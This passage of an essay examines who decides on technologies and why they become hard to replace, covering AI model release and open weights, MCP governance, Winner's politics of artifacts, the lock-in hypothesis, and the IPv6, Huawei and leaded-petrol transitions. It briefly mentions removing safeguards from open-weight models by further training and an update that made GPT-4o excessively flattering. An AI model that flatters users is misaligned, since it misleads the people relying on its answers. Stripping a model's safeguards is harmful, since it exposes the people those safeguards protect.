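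For example, one of four actors might estimate the initiative's value at 0.9. On average half of any such estimate is error, so this one alone suggests a true value of about 0.45, and the initiative still looks worthwhile. But this actor's decision makes a difference only if the other three have all declined, and that would be evidence that the estimate is too high.

People rarely have the numbers for this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose simpler rules. Actors could defer to existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines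 in February 1975.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society has gained a great deal from people who acted without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede doubts about the historical record in their 2016 paper. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some rashness was a useful correction. Neither argument is based on a count of cases.

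The objection is strongest for actions that someone can undo. The occasional success may then justify the harm that mistakes do in the meantime and the effort of correcting them. The objection is much weaker for actions like Thomas Austin's. Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

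### Releasing an AI model

A company decides alone whether to offer an AI model through its own service, and it alone writes the rules for how the model should behave. If it is wrong, it can change or withdraw the model. But it has less control over whether a capability becomes available when others can build something similar. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing misuse. That August two computer scientists published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, and OpenAI released its own in November.

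One developer's restraint may therefore achieve little. If one of the five actors in the earlier example decided never to go ahead, the chance that someone would wrongly do so would fall only from 41% to 34%.

A developer that has published an open-weight model can delete the original files, publish a corrected version or change the licence, but none of this alters copies on other people's computers. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, including to remove its safeguards, and share the result. One developer can decide to release a model, but withdrawing it completely would require every holder, possibly thousands of people, to delete it.

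Sharing a model's parameters with a select group is an unreliable compromise, because any one recipient can release the model. If 100 researchers each had an independent 1% chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak would be 63%. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and somebody posted the parameters online within about a week.

Because of this difference, it can make sense to offer a model as a service but not to publish its parameters. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in a year would bring benefits worth 1, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that would cause harm worth 50 and that another year of testing would reveal. If the developer publishes the parameters now, the expected harm is 2.5, so it should wait. If it runs the model itself and could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the expected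 harm is 0.25, so it should go ahead.

The numbers are invented, and the answer could change for two reasons. Open weights have benefits that a company's own service lacks, such as protection from sudden withdrawal. Publishing a model may also add little risk if an equally capable one is already public. Every later developer can use this second argument once the first has published, so the first publication matters most.

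### Who votes on an agent protocol

AI agents need a way to use other software, and many developers don't want to write a separate connection for every combination of model and program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared standard for these connections. An agent can use it to search a company's files, for example. If developers build enough products around one protocol, it could become as hard to change as a railway gauge.

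In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block are its founding contributors (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others also back it. According to *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the new foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, members and new projects, while the protocol's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. Anthropic also promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that how the project makes decisions would not change.

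*Governance for MCP* (2025) allows anyone to propose a change to the Model Context Protocol by posting it publicly, but the proposal then needs a sponsor among the maintainers. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. They are expected to explain their reasoning in public. The governance document lists two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers.

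Maintainer seats in the Model Context Protocol project belong to individuals, not companies. Maintainers have no fixed term and keep their seats if they change employers. The project's governance proposal says this is meant to stop any single organisation from capturing the project. The safeguard is only partial because maintainers still have employers. For example, the *Maintainer update* (2026) announced in April that Clare Liguori, then a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services, had become a Core Maintainer. The governance document also sets no limit on how many maintainers may work for the same company.

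This arrangement is closer to a single decision-maker with a voting council than to a committee where every member has a veto. One reluctant company cannot stop a change that the other maintainers support, so deadlock should be less of a problem. But everyone who builds on the protocol depends heavily on the judgement of two people.

The Core Maintainers cannot reduce that dependence on their own initiative, because only a Lead Maintainer may propose an amendment to the governance rules. An amendment then needs a comment period of at least five days, the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. *Governance Succession and Amendment* defends the restriction as a way to prevent constant changes to the rules.

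The licence allows anyone to copy and modify the specification, so a dissatisfied company can leave and develop its own version of the protocol. But that version would be of little use unless many developers adopted it. A large AI company might persuade them to, but a small one probably could not.

Governments and the public in countries that mostly import AI have even less influence. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined national AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches and other public statements. All the strategies strongly emphasised economic development, but few of the documents paid much attention to dependence on foreign technology. The documents show what governments emphasise in public, which may differ from their private concerns. Iluobe and Selvan also note that African countries have limited representation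 where international AI rules are made.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting only those who can build a technology vote on it also biases the result. Some people cannot build it because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among AI developers would exclude these people, along with most of those whom the decision affects.

### Whether competition decides instead

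A different objection is that it hardly matters who decides, because military and economic competition will select the same technologies anyway. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, made this argument in 2015 and repeated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that people can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains wealth or military strength from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

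The argument is most convincing when a technology gives its users a large advantage over rivals without it. Nuclear submarines could stay underwater for weeks, and the Soviet Union soon built its own. The argument is less convincing about which version people adopt when several would work. Britain and Canada generated electricity for decades without relying on light-water reactors, and no competitor forced them to switch. Many electricity companies also had regional monopolies and could pass extra costs on to their customers, so a somewhat worse reactor would not have put them out of business.

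By the same reasoning, if AI agents greatly reduce a company's costs, its competitors will probably have to use them too, whatever any one developer decides. Competition is less likely to determine which protocol those agents use, because companies could do equally well with any of several. The maintainers of MCP may therefore have considerable influence over how agents connect to other software, but almost none over whether businesses adopt agents.

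Users can also reject what experts and officials choose for them. Most of the biologists who liked the Worm Community System never signed on, and few countries adopted the international household plug. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted in a referendum not to start a finished light-water power station at Zwentendorf. In each case people had something else to use and could decide for themselves whether to adopt the new system.

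A refusal has much less effect unless both conditions hold. A household that dislikes light-water reactors still receives electricity from them through the shared grid. Someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid them at home, but cannot have a benefits office assess their claim without the model it uses for all other claims.

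## How technical systems carry social arrangements

Claimants who cannot avoid a benefits office's AI model are also bound by its settings, such as how suspicious a claim must look before the office delays payment. A stricter threshold catches more fraud but makes more honest people wait. Parliament could debate where to set it, but a software engineer may have already made that choice.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argued that technical choices often settle political questions. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He thought technologies could be political in two ways: people can settle a dispute through the design of a device or system, and some technologies may require, or at least suit, a particular form of authority.

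### Settling a dispute by design

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated 500,000 dollars on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. He was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders, and unskilled workers could run the machines. Winner, drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, reports that the new castings were worse and cost more. The company stopped using the machines after three years, but by then it had destroyed the union. Abandoning a technology therefore does not necessarily restore the social arrangement it replaced.

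A technical system can exclude people without anyone intending it. Designers of American buses, buildings and pavements long neglected disabled people, and many could not move about freely as a result. Much of this infrastructure changed only after disabled people organised in the 1970s and drew attention to the problem.

After people decide to adopt a technology, they still have to choose its features. The historian David Noble compared two ways of automating machine tools. In one, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. In the other, called numerical control, someone in an office could write the instructions. The basic components were similar, but numerical control made managers less dependent on the machinist.

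Winner compared innovations with legislation, because both establish a framework for public life that can last for generations. In his view, "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their choices. He concluded that citizens should examine a new highway or television network as carefully as they would a new law.

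Technologies are like laws in that both bind people who had no part in the decision, but they are less alike in how people make and undo them. A legislature publishes its laws and can repeal them by a vote. A company can change a product without telling anyone, and a motorway still has to be demolished after a vote to remove it.

Arthur's model supports the claim that latitude is greatest early on, since steering adoption is far easier before one technology has pulled ahead. But that is also when people know least about what a technology will do, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. The later changes to buses and buildings show that the first choice is not always final.

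### The Long Island parkway bridges

Winner's best-known example is some 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s onwards, had them built with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. On Winner's account, Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from his public park at Jones Beach.

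The evidence comes from two interviews in Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed decades later how low one bridge was and measured the next at eleven feet. Unlike Shapiro, he had to infer Moses's motive from the height. Caro also reported that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach and, in a passage quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, that Black groups found it very difficult to get permits for chartered buses.

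The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this account in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). American parkways did not admit buses or lorries anyway, with one exception near Washington. Long Island already had a railway and many ordinary roads, so visitors did not need the parkways to reach the coast. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little benefit.

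An opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, adds that a bus company published a timetable for Jones Beach in the summer of 1937, with several daily routes from Flushing in Queens. It also quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who says the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges attributed their height to cost.

In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella checked whether Robert Moses's bridges were unusually low. He compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that the Southern State bridges were usually lower by a foot or more. NYC Urbanism gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below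 eight feet.

These measurements count against the idea that Moses simply followed the usual practice, but they do not show why he built lower. He may have wanted to save money, but we would still have to explain why he saved more on this parkway than other builders did on theirs. The ban on buses does not rule out Shapiro's account, because a later official could lift the ban with a signature but would have to rebuild the bridges before buses could pass.

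It is harder to show that the bridges kept many people from the beach. Buses could use local roads, although Caro described those trips as long and arduous. In 1951 Moses reported that low-income families were going to Coney Island instead because of the 80-cent one-way fare. Joerges heard from correspondents that few poor Black people visited Jones Beach even after many more of them had cars, though he did not conduct a survey. Fares and permits may have excluded more people than the bridges did.

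In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges did not claim that his own version was definitive. He objected mainly to looking for the power of things in their material form rather than in the words of people who speak for them. This objection seems too strong for a bridge. A bus twelve feet tall cannot pass under a bridge with nine feet of clearance, whatever anyone says about it, but people still decide whether passengers have another way to travel.

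### The tomato harvester

From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that could harvest a row of tomatoes in a single pass. Hand pickers went through a field three or four times and left unripe fruit for later. The machine handled tomatoes roughly, so researchers also bred harder varieties. According to Winner, the machine cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton.

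The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, yet the state produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. Winner attributed these changes largely to the size and price of the harvesters, which cost more than 50,000 dollars each.

The machine's price of 50,000 dollars helps explain why large growers gained most. If the saving per ton excludes that price, a grower would have to harvest between about 7,000 and 10,000 tons to recover it. That would take two years or less at 5,000 tons a year, but at least 14 years at 500 tons a year, which may be longer than the machine lasts.

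The harvester may not have driven out all 3,400 growers. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts. Hand pickers would have become scarcer even without the machine, and some small farms would probably have closed. A comparison with similar crops that no machine could harvest would help separate these causes. The job losses are easier to connect to the harvester because it did the pickers' work, but the number it caused depends on how many pickers growers could otherwise have hired.

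The effects also depended on who owned the machines. A contractor or cooperative could have bought one for several small farms, although sharing would have been harder when crops ripened in the same weeks. Engineers later added electronic sorters, which Winner thought altered the balance of wealth and power again.

Winner argued that agricultural research at public universities had favoured large businesses for decades. He did not accuse the inventors of a plot, and he cited William Friedland and Amy Barton, who had studied the controversy and concluded that the original developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. California Rural Legal Assistance, which represented farm workers and others, sued the University of California for spending public money on research that favoured large businesses. The university replied that accepting this argument would end all research with any practical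 use. But a university can also do practical research for small farms, so the reply did not settle which research the public should pay for.

### When a technology needs a certain kind of authority

Some technologies may leave designers with much less choice. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need obedient workers even after a socialist revolution, because so many tasks have to be coordinated. Winner noted that such arguments differ in whether they claim a technology requires a form of authority or merely suits it, and in whether that authority applies only to the people who run the technology or to society at large.

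| | Among the people who run it | In society at large |
|---|---|---|
| The technology requires it | An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command | Plutonium fuel needs surveillance of the public to prevent theft |
| The technology suits it | Large railways work well under central management | Solar power goes well with local democracy |

Some claims that a technology requires a particular social arrangement are stronger than others. Winner considered the atomic bomb the most obvious case, but also a special one. For railways he relied on the business historian Alfred Chandler, who found that traditional family firms could not coordinate so many trains, repairs and stations. This is good evidence against family firms but weaker evidence against worker management, which few railways tried. Winner mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible alternatives.

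Saying that a technical system "requires" authority also involves an unstated judgement about what people are prepared to give up. If a railway ran slightly late because its staff voted on the timetable, passengers might reasonably accept the delay. The need for authority can also vary with circumstances. Winner observed that a ship at sea may need a captain, but one out of service at the dock needs only a caretaker.

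A need for surveillance may arise only after people have adopted a technology. The legal scholar Russell Ayres argued that once someone had stolen plutonium, the case for searching the whole country to recover it would be overwhelming. People who value their privacy could then have good reason to accept searches they would have rejected before the country used plutonium. Langdon Winner thought this was a reason to consider civil liberties when deciding whether to use plutonium at all.

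### Technological momentum

Hughes used the term "momentum" for a large system's resistance to change, which builds up over time. People can shape a system fairly easily when it is young, but as it matures, it increasingly influences the society around it. Hughes developed the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply.

Electrification was easy to obstruct in its early years. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, mentions that apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England held it up for many years. In Chicago, 20 companies were competing in 1892, when Samuel Insull took over a small one. He used alternating current to send power over longer distances and large steam turbines to produce it more cheaply. By 1907 he had a virtual monopoly.

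Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes how other people then acquired reasons to keep the American power system growing. Insull had argued since 1898 for government regulation, which would make borrowing cheaper by reassuring investors and would protect power companies from municipal takeovers. Regulators gained some prestige from an industry whose prices kept falling. In 2004 dollars, a household paid about $5.44 for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970. Banks profited from lending to the industry, manufacturers sold it larger turbines, and universities trained its engineers.

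Technological determinism gives people a smaller role than Hughes's account does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from a weak form, in which technology and society influence each other but technology has more influence. Hughes's account of a mature system resembles the weak form. But he did not think technology dominated from the beginning, and he attributed a system's persistence to machines, organisations and people, who can lose control or change their minds.

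This happened in the American electricity industry beginning in the 1960s. Turbines stopped becoming more efficient, the largest ones proved unreliable, and fuel prices rose sharply in 1973. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which encouraged renewable energy and small plants that sold electricity and used their leftover heat. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, the success of these plants persuaded many officials that generating electricity did not have to be a monopoly, a change that Congress had not intended to start.

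The example shows that a system can change direction without a war, but not how much the law could have achieved by itself, because technical limits and the energy crisis had already weakened the industry. It also shows a difficulty in testing the theory. If the only evidence of a system's momentum is that the system persisted, momentum cannot explain why it persisted. The concept explains more if researchers can measure momentum separately, for example by the years left on a power station's loans or the number of engineers trained to run it.

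### Who chooses an AI model's defaults

Training a leading AI model is expensive, which favours large companies. This expense does not require one company to control how every copy behaves, since anyone can adapt an open-weight model. But a developer that hosts its own model chooses how it initially behaves for every user.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023, taken partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff. Each company decides when to amend its document. Outsiders can read and criticise the text but have no vote on it.

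Both companies keep some rules fixed and treat others as defaults. A business that builds a product on one of their models can change many of the defaults, and its users can change some of them too. For example, if a model normally presents several sides of a moral dispute, a religious charity could instruct it to answer from the charity's own tradition. Someone using the charity's service might see the answer but not the instruction. If nobody changes a default, the developer's choice can reach users of several products, including people who have never heard of the developer.

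A published rule does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the published rule gave outsiders a standard by which to judge the mistake.

Developers have also asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. Only about half of the principles matched Anthropic's own. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test and was about equally capable in language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the whole list, but it later added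 a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for Claude 3.

In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec. It then changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. Both exercises gave the public some influence over the content of the rules, but none over who makes the final decision.

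### Feedback between users and models

Public consultation assumes that people's views are independent of the models they are judging, which may become less true as people use AI to form their opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from what those users write. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and lasting while its rivals fade, with or without a switching cost.

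In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation, tells the AI their estimate and how confident they are, and adjusts their estimate after seeing the AI's. The people do not communicate with one another. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it includes their earlier views, so they count those views twice, become more confident than they should be, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

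Suppose an AI gives weight λ₁ to the stated confidence of each of 100 people, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the influence of old evidence by 100λ₁λ₂. If both weights are 0.095, the multiplier is about 0.9, so the influence of old evidence fades and new observations lead everyone to the right answer. If both are 0.105, the multiplier is about 1.1, so that influence grows faster than new observations can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With *N* participants, including the AI, this happens when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1.

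Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, because 100 people and an AI system need to give each other only just over a tenth of full weight. But they acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so adding users does not automatically produce lock-in.

A "wrong answer" here is any answer that is not exactly right. With both weights at 0.105, the model's equations imply a typical final error of only about 2% of the error in a single observation. The more serious problem is that later observations have almost no effect, so the group would barely respond if the true value changed.

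The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority was supposed to be an expert, but it took its beliefs from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. On all four, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. The result was similar in eight runs.

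This is weak evidence about people. The same language model played every part, so its own leanings could have caused some of the agreement. The mathematical model also does not explain why the group became extreme. In the Ginsburg case, the average view began near the middle of the scale and ended at around 0.9 out of 1. Double counting alone should have made the group more certain of a view near its starting average.

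Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in actual use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and scored how varied they were, from 0 if the concepts were identical to 1 if they were all unrelated. The main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

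| What they examined | Change in the diversity of users' concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over time with GPT-4 | Fell |
| Trend over time with GPT-3.5 | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downwards each time |
| The most active 1% of users, after adjusting for other differences | Fell after version changes, but chance could plausibly explain it (*p* = 0.07) |

The version changes provide the best evidence. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. For one of the GPT-3.5 updates, however, other measures of diversity gave unclear or conflicting results.

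Even a clear bend would not show that the feedback loop caused it, because a new model version may have different abilities and people may use it for different tasks. The WildChat data do not show whether beliefs that users picked up from one model entered the training of the next. They also record what people wrote about, not what they believed, and two people could discuss abortion all year without disagreeing any less. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell.

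Jedlička criticises some accounts of gradual AI risk for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out people's resistance. Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of belief lock-in has a similar gap. They acknowledge that fact-checking, or AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, could counteract the feedback loop, but their model includes neither.

A randomised experiment could provide better evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that would alter a chatbot's answers for some users but not others, which could show whether the answers change what people think. To test the complete loop, a developer would also have to train new models on what each group wrote afterwards and see whether the models' answers differed.

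## Why replacement stalls and what has made it succeed

In the earlier example, ten offices kept an old program although all of them would have been better off with a new one. Economists call this excess inertia. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one, depending on what the firms know about each other.

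### Two firms and a better system

Suppose two firms that work together use the same old system. If both move to a better one, each gains 3. A firm that moves alone loses 2, because it pays for a system it cannot share with its partner. A firm that stays gains nothing, whatever the other does.

| | The other firm moves | The other firm stays |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that moves | 3 | −2 |
| A firm that stays | 0 | 0 |

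Both firms moving is an equilibrium, and so is both staying, meaning that in either case neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

If a firm thinks the other will move with probability *p*, moving is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 2. This is positive only when *p* is above 40%. Two firms that both want the new system will therefore keep the old one if each thinks the other has a 30% chance of moving.

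Farrell and Saloner found that this trap disappears when firms have the same preferences and know everything about one another. Once one firm switches, the other chooses between payoffs of 3 and 0, so it follows. The first firm can predict this, so it has no reason to wait. But if it suspects that its partner prefers the old system, it may not take the risk. The partner may have the same doubt, so neither switches first even though each would follow the other. Talking helps if both want the change, but it helps less if one prefers the old system, because that firm has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

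The more partners a firm needs to move with it, the more confident it must be that each one will. Suppose a firm that moves gains 3 if all nine of its partners also move, and otherwise loses 2. It breaks even on average when the chance of all nine moving is 40%. If the partners decide independently, the firm must think each of them about 90% likely to move for the chance to be that high.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied users who cannot all change standards at once. Early adopters of a new standard suffer most from incompatibility, which favours the old one. But newcomers can also abandon an old standard too readily, because they ignore the harm to people who still use it. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. Suppose ten newcomers would each gain 1 from a new system, while ten existing users would each lose 3 as support for the old one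 dwindled. The newcomers would choose the new system, and the two groups together would lose 20.

### The internet's unfinished change of address

The internet has been moving to a new addressing system since the 1990s, with no common switchover date and no one in charge. The original system, Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), writes each address as 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1990 the engineer Frank Solensky forecast that one heavily used category of addresses would run out in 1994. Engineers found ways to ration the supply and designed a successor, IPv6, whose addresses have 128 binary digits.

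An earlier change of protocol had been quick. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, recounts that the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, could address only 256 machines before it adopted the protocol that became IPv4. Its operators restarted every machine with the new protocol on a set date, 1 January 1983. By the 1990s the internet consisted of many independent networks, and nobody could order them all to switch at once.

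An IPv6 device cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to run both systems until everyone else has adopted it too. According to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4. Its main benefit was to avoid a future shortage of addresses. Few applications used IPv6, so internet providers saw little point in offering it, which left developers with little reason to write applications for it.

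Meanwhile, network operators began sharing the old addresses through network address translation (NAT). A home router gives each device a private address but sends all traffic out under one public address. It numbers each connection so that it can return replies to the right device. A provider could introduce NAT without waiting for anyone else. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion public addresses, or roughly seven devices to each.

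In the two-firm game, a gateway can help or hinder the change, depending on whether it makes moving or staying more attractive. If a translator reduced the loss from moving alone from 2 to 0.5, a firm would move once it thought the other had more than about a 14% chance of moving. If address sharing instead raised the value of staying from 0 to 2, a firm would move only if it thought that chance, *p*, was above 80% (5*p* − 2 > 2). If staying were worth more than 3, a firm would not move even if it were certain that the other would.

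The first gateways for carrying IPv6 traffic through IPv4 networks were unreliable. With the 6to4 method, 20–30% of connections failed, and with Teredo, about 40% did. APNIC recalls that these failures damaged IPv6's reputation. Today, content delivery networks can offer a site over both protocols even if its own servers support only one.

As some networks adopt IPv6, those still relying on IPv4 face somewhat less pressure to switch. Web browsers prefer IPv6 when both protocols are available, so each provider that adds IPv6 needs fewer shared IPv4 addresses. In 2024 the market price of an IPv4 address stayed at about 30 to 40 dollars, with no sign of a growing shortage.

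In April 2026 Google measured IPv6 use among its users at 50% for the first time. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts worldwide capability at 42%. APNIC, which adjusts its figures for the number of internet users in each country, suggests treating the two estimates as a likely range. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, cautions that IPv6 carries only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks connect to one another. That figure probably understates home use, because providers keep copies of popular videos inside their own networks, and the companies that supply them have mostly adopted IPv6.

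*What's going on with IPv6?* (Huston, 2025) reports that engineers in the early 1990s expected the switch to IPv6 to take five years at most. In 2024, APNIC projected that it would finish in late 2045. The projection extends the recent trend in a straight line, but adoption varies greatly between countries. In the United States, it hardly rose between 2019 and 2024. In India, the mobile company Reliance Jio, a newcomer with less old equipment to protect, deployed IPv6 on a large scale.

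APNIC argues that this slow progress is not a failure, since providers had good reason to keep using networks they had already paid for. Sharing addresses does cause problems, many of them for other people. Developers must write more complicated software to connect two devices directly, and a website that blocks an attacker's address may also block innocent people who share it. Huston asks whether the transition still needs to finish, since most services are now identified by name and depend less on fixed addresses. If it doesn't, the gateway has removed much of the reason for the replacement.

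### Three changes that governments ordered

Governments directed Sweden's switch to driving on the right, the end of leaded petrol for cars and the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from telephone networks. The Huawei case differs enough between Britain and the United States that this section shows the two countries separately.

| | Sweden's driving side | Leaded petrol for cars | Huawei in Britain | Huawei in the United States |
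|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Parliament | National governments, with a UN campaign | The government, using powers from Parliament | Congress and the telecoms regulator |
| Substitute | Driving on the right | Unleaded petrol | Equipment from other makers, such as Ericsson | Equipment from approved makers |
| Deadline | 3 September 1967 | Different in each country | End of 2027 for 5G networks | 8 May 2026 for most recipients |
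| Who paid | Vehicle owners, through a special tax | Refiners and drivers | Network operators | Mostly the federal government |
| Cost | About 600 million kronor | About 600 million dollars in 1986 for a sharp cut in the United States | About £500 million for BT alone | 4.98 billion dollars in approved estimates |
| Delay | None once Parliament had decided | Over 12 years past the UN campaign's 2008 target | Up to 11 months for interim deadlines, which BT still missed | 73 of 126 projects not certified complete in June 2026 |

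In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway. All of Sweden's land neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, everyone had to change at once, because a driver who changed sides alone would have caused a crash. The authorities kept most private traffic off the roads that night. At 4:50 on a Sunday morning, the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed to the other side of the road and waited until five o'clock. The country had spent four years preparing junctions, signs and buses. These preparations, and the law behind them, gave each driver good reason to expect that everyone else would comply.

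Drivers could switch from leaded to unleaded petrol at different times, because a car that runs on unleaded works just as well if other people still use leaded. American regulators required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, since lead would ruin the catalytic converters that manufacturers were about to fit to new cars. Drivers of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol while refiners reduced its lead content. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

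The UN Environment Programme began a worldwide campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when more than 100 countries still sold it. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped by January 2006, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, continued until July 2021. Some refineries needed expensive changes, while much of the harm fell on children and other people who had no say in what the refineries produced. Suppliers also had an interest in delay. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribery offences connected with its sales to Iraq and Indonesia. Excess inertia explains little of the delay. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

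British operators had more difficulty replacing Huawei because they had to keep their networks running. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the equipment connecting phones to 5G networks. American sanctions in May cut the company off from the chip technology it relied on, and British security officials said they could no longer vouch for its future products. In July the National Security Council banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

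ITPro's *Vodafone, BT* reports that BT had warned that removing the equipment within three years would cause blackouts for customers. BT and Vodafone had asked for at least five years, and both later told MPs that the 2027 date was acceptable. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* notes that the minister responsible still expected the ban to delay 5G by up to two years.

The UK government made the deadline legally binding for 35 operators in October 2022. It also extended two interim deadlines because, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the original dates could have caused outages for some operators' customers. One covered the network core, which directs traffic and manages users' connections. ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024) reports that BT missed even the extended date of 31 December 2023.

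Vodafone's chief network officer complained that operators received no extra money and said the company had scaled back its 5G plans as a result, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. Replacement without extra funding can therefore leave customers with slower or more limited service. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported in January that the swap-out was taking longer than expected.

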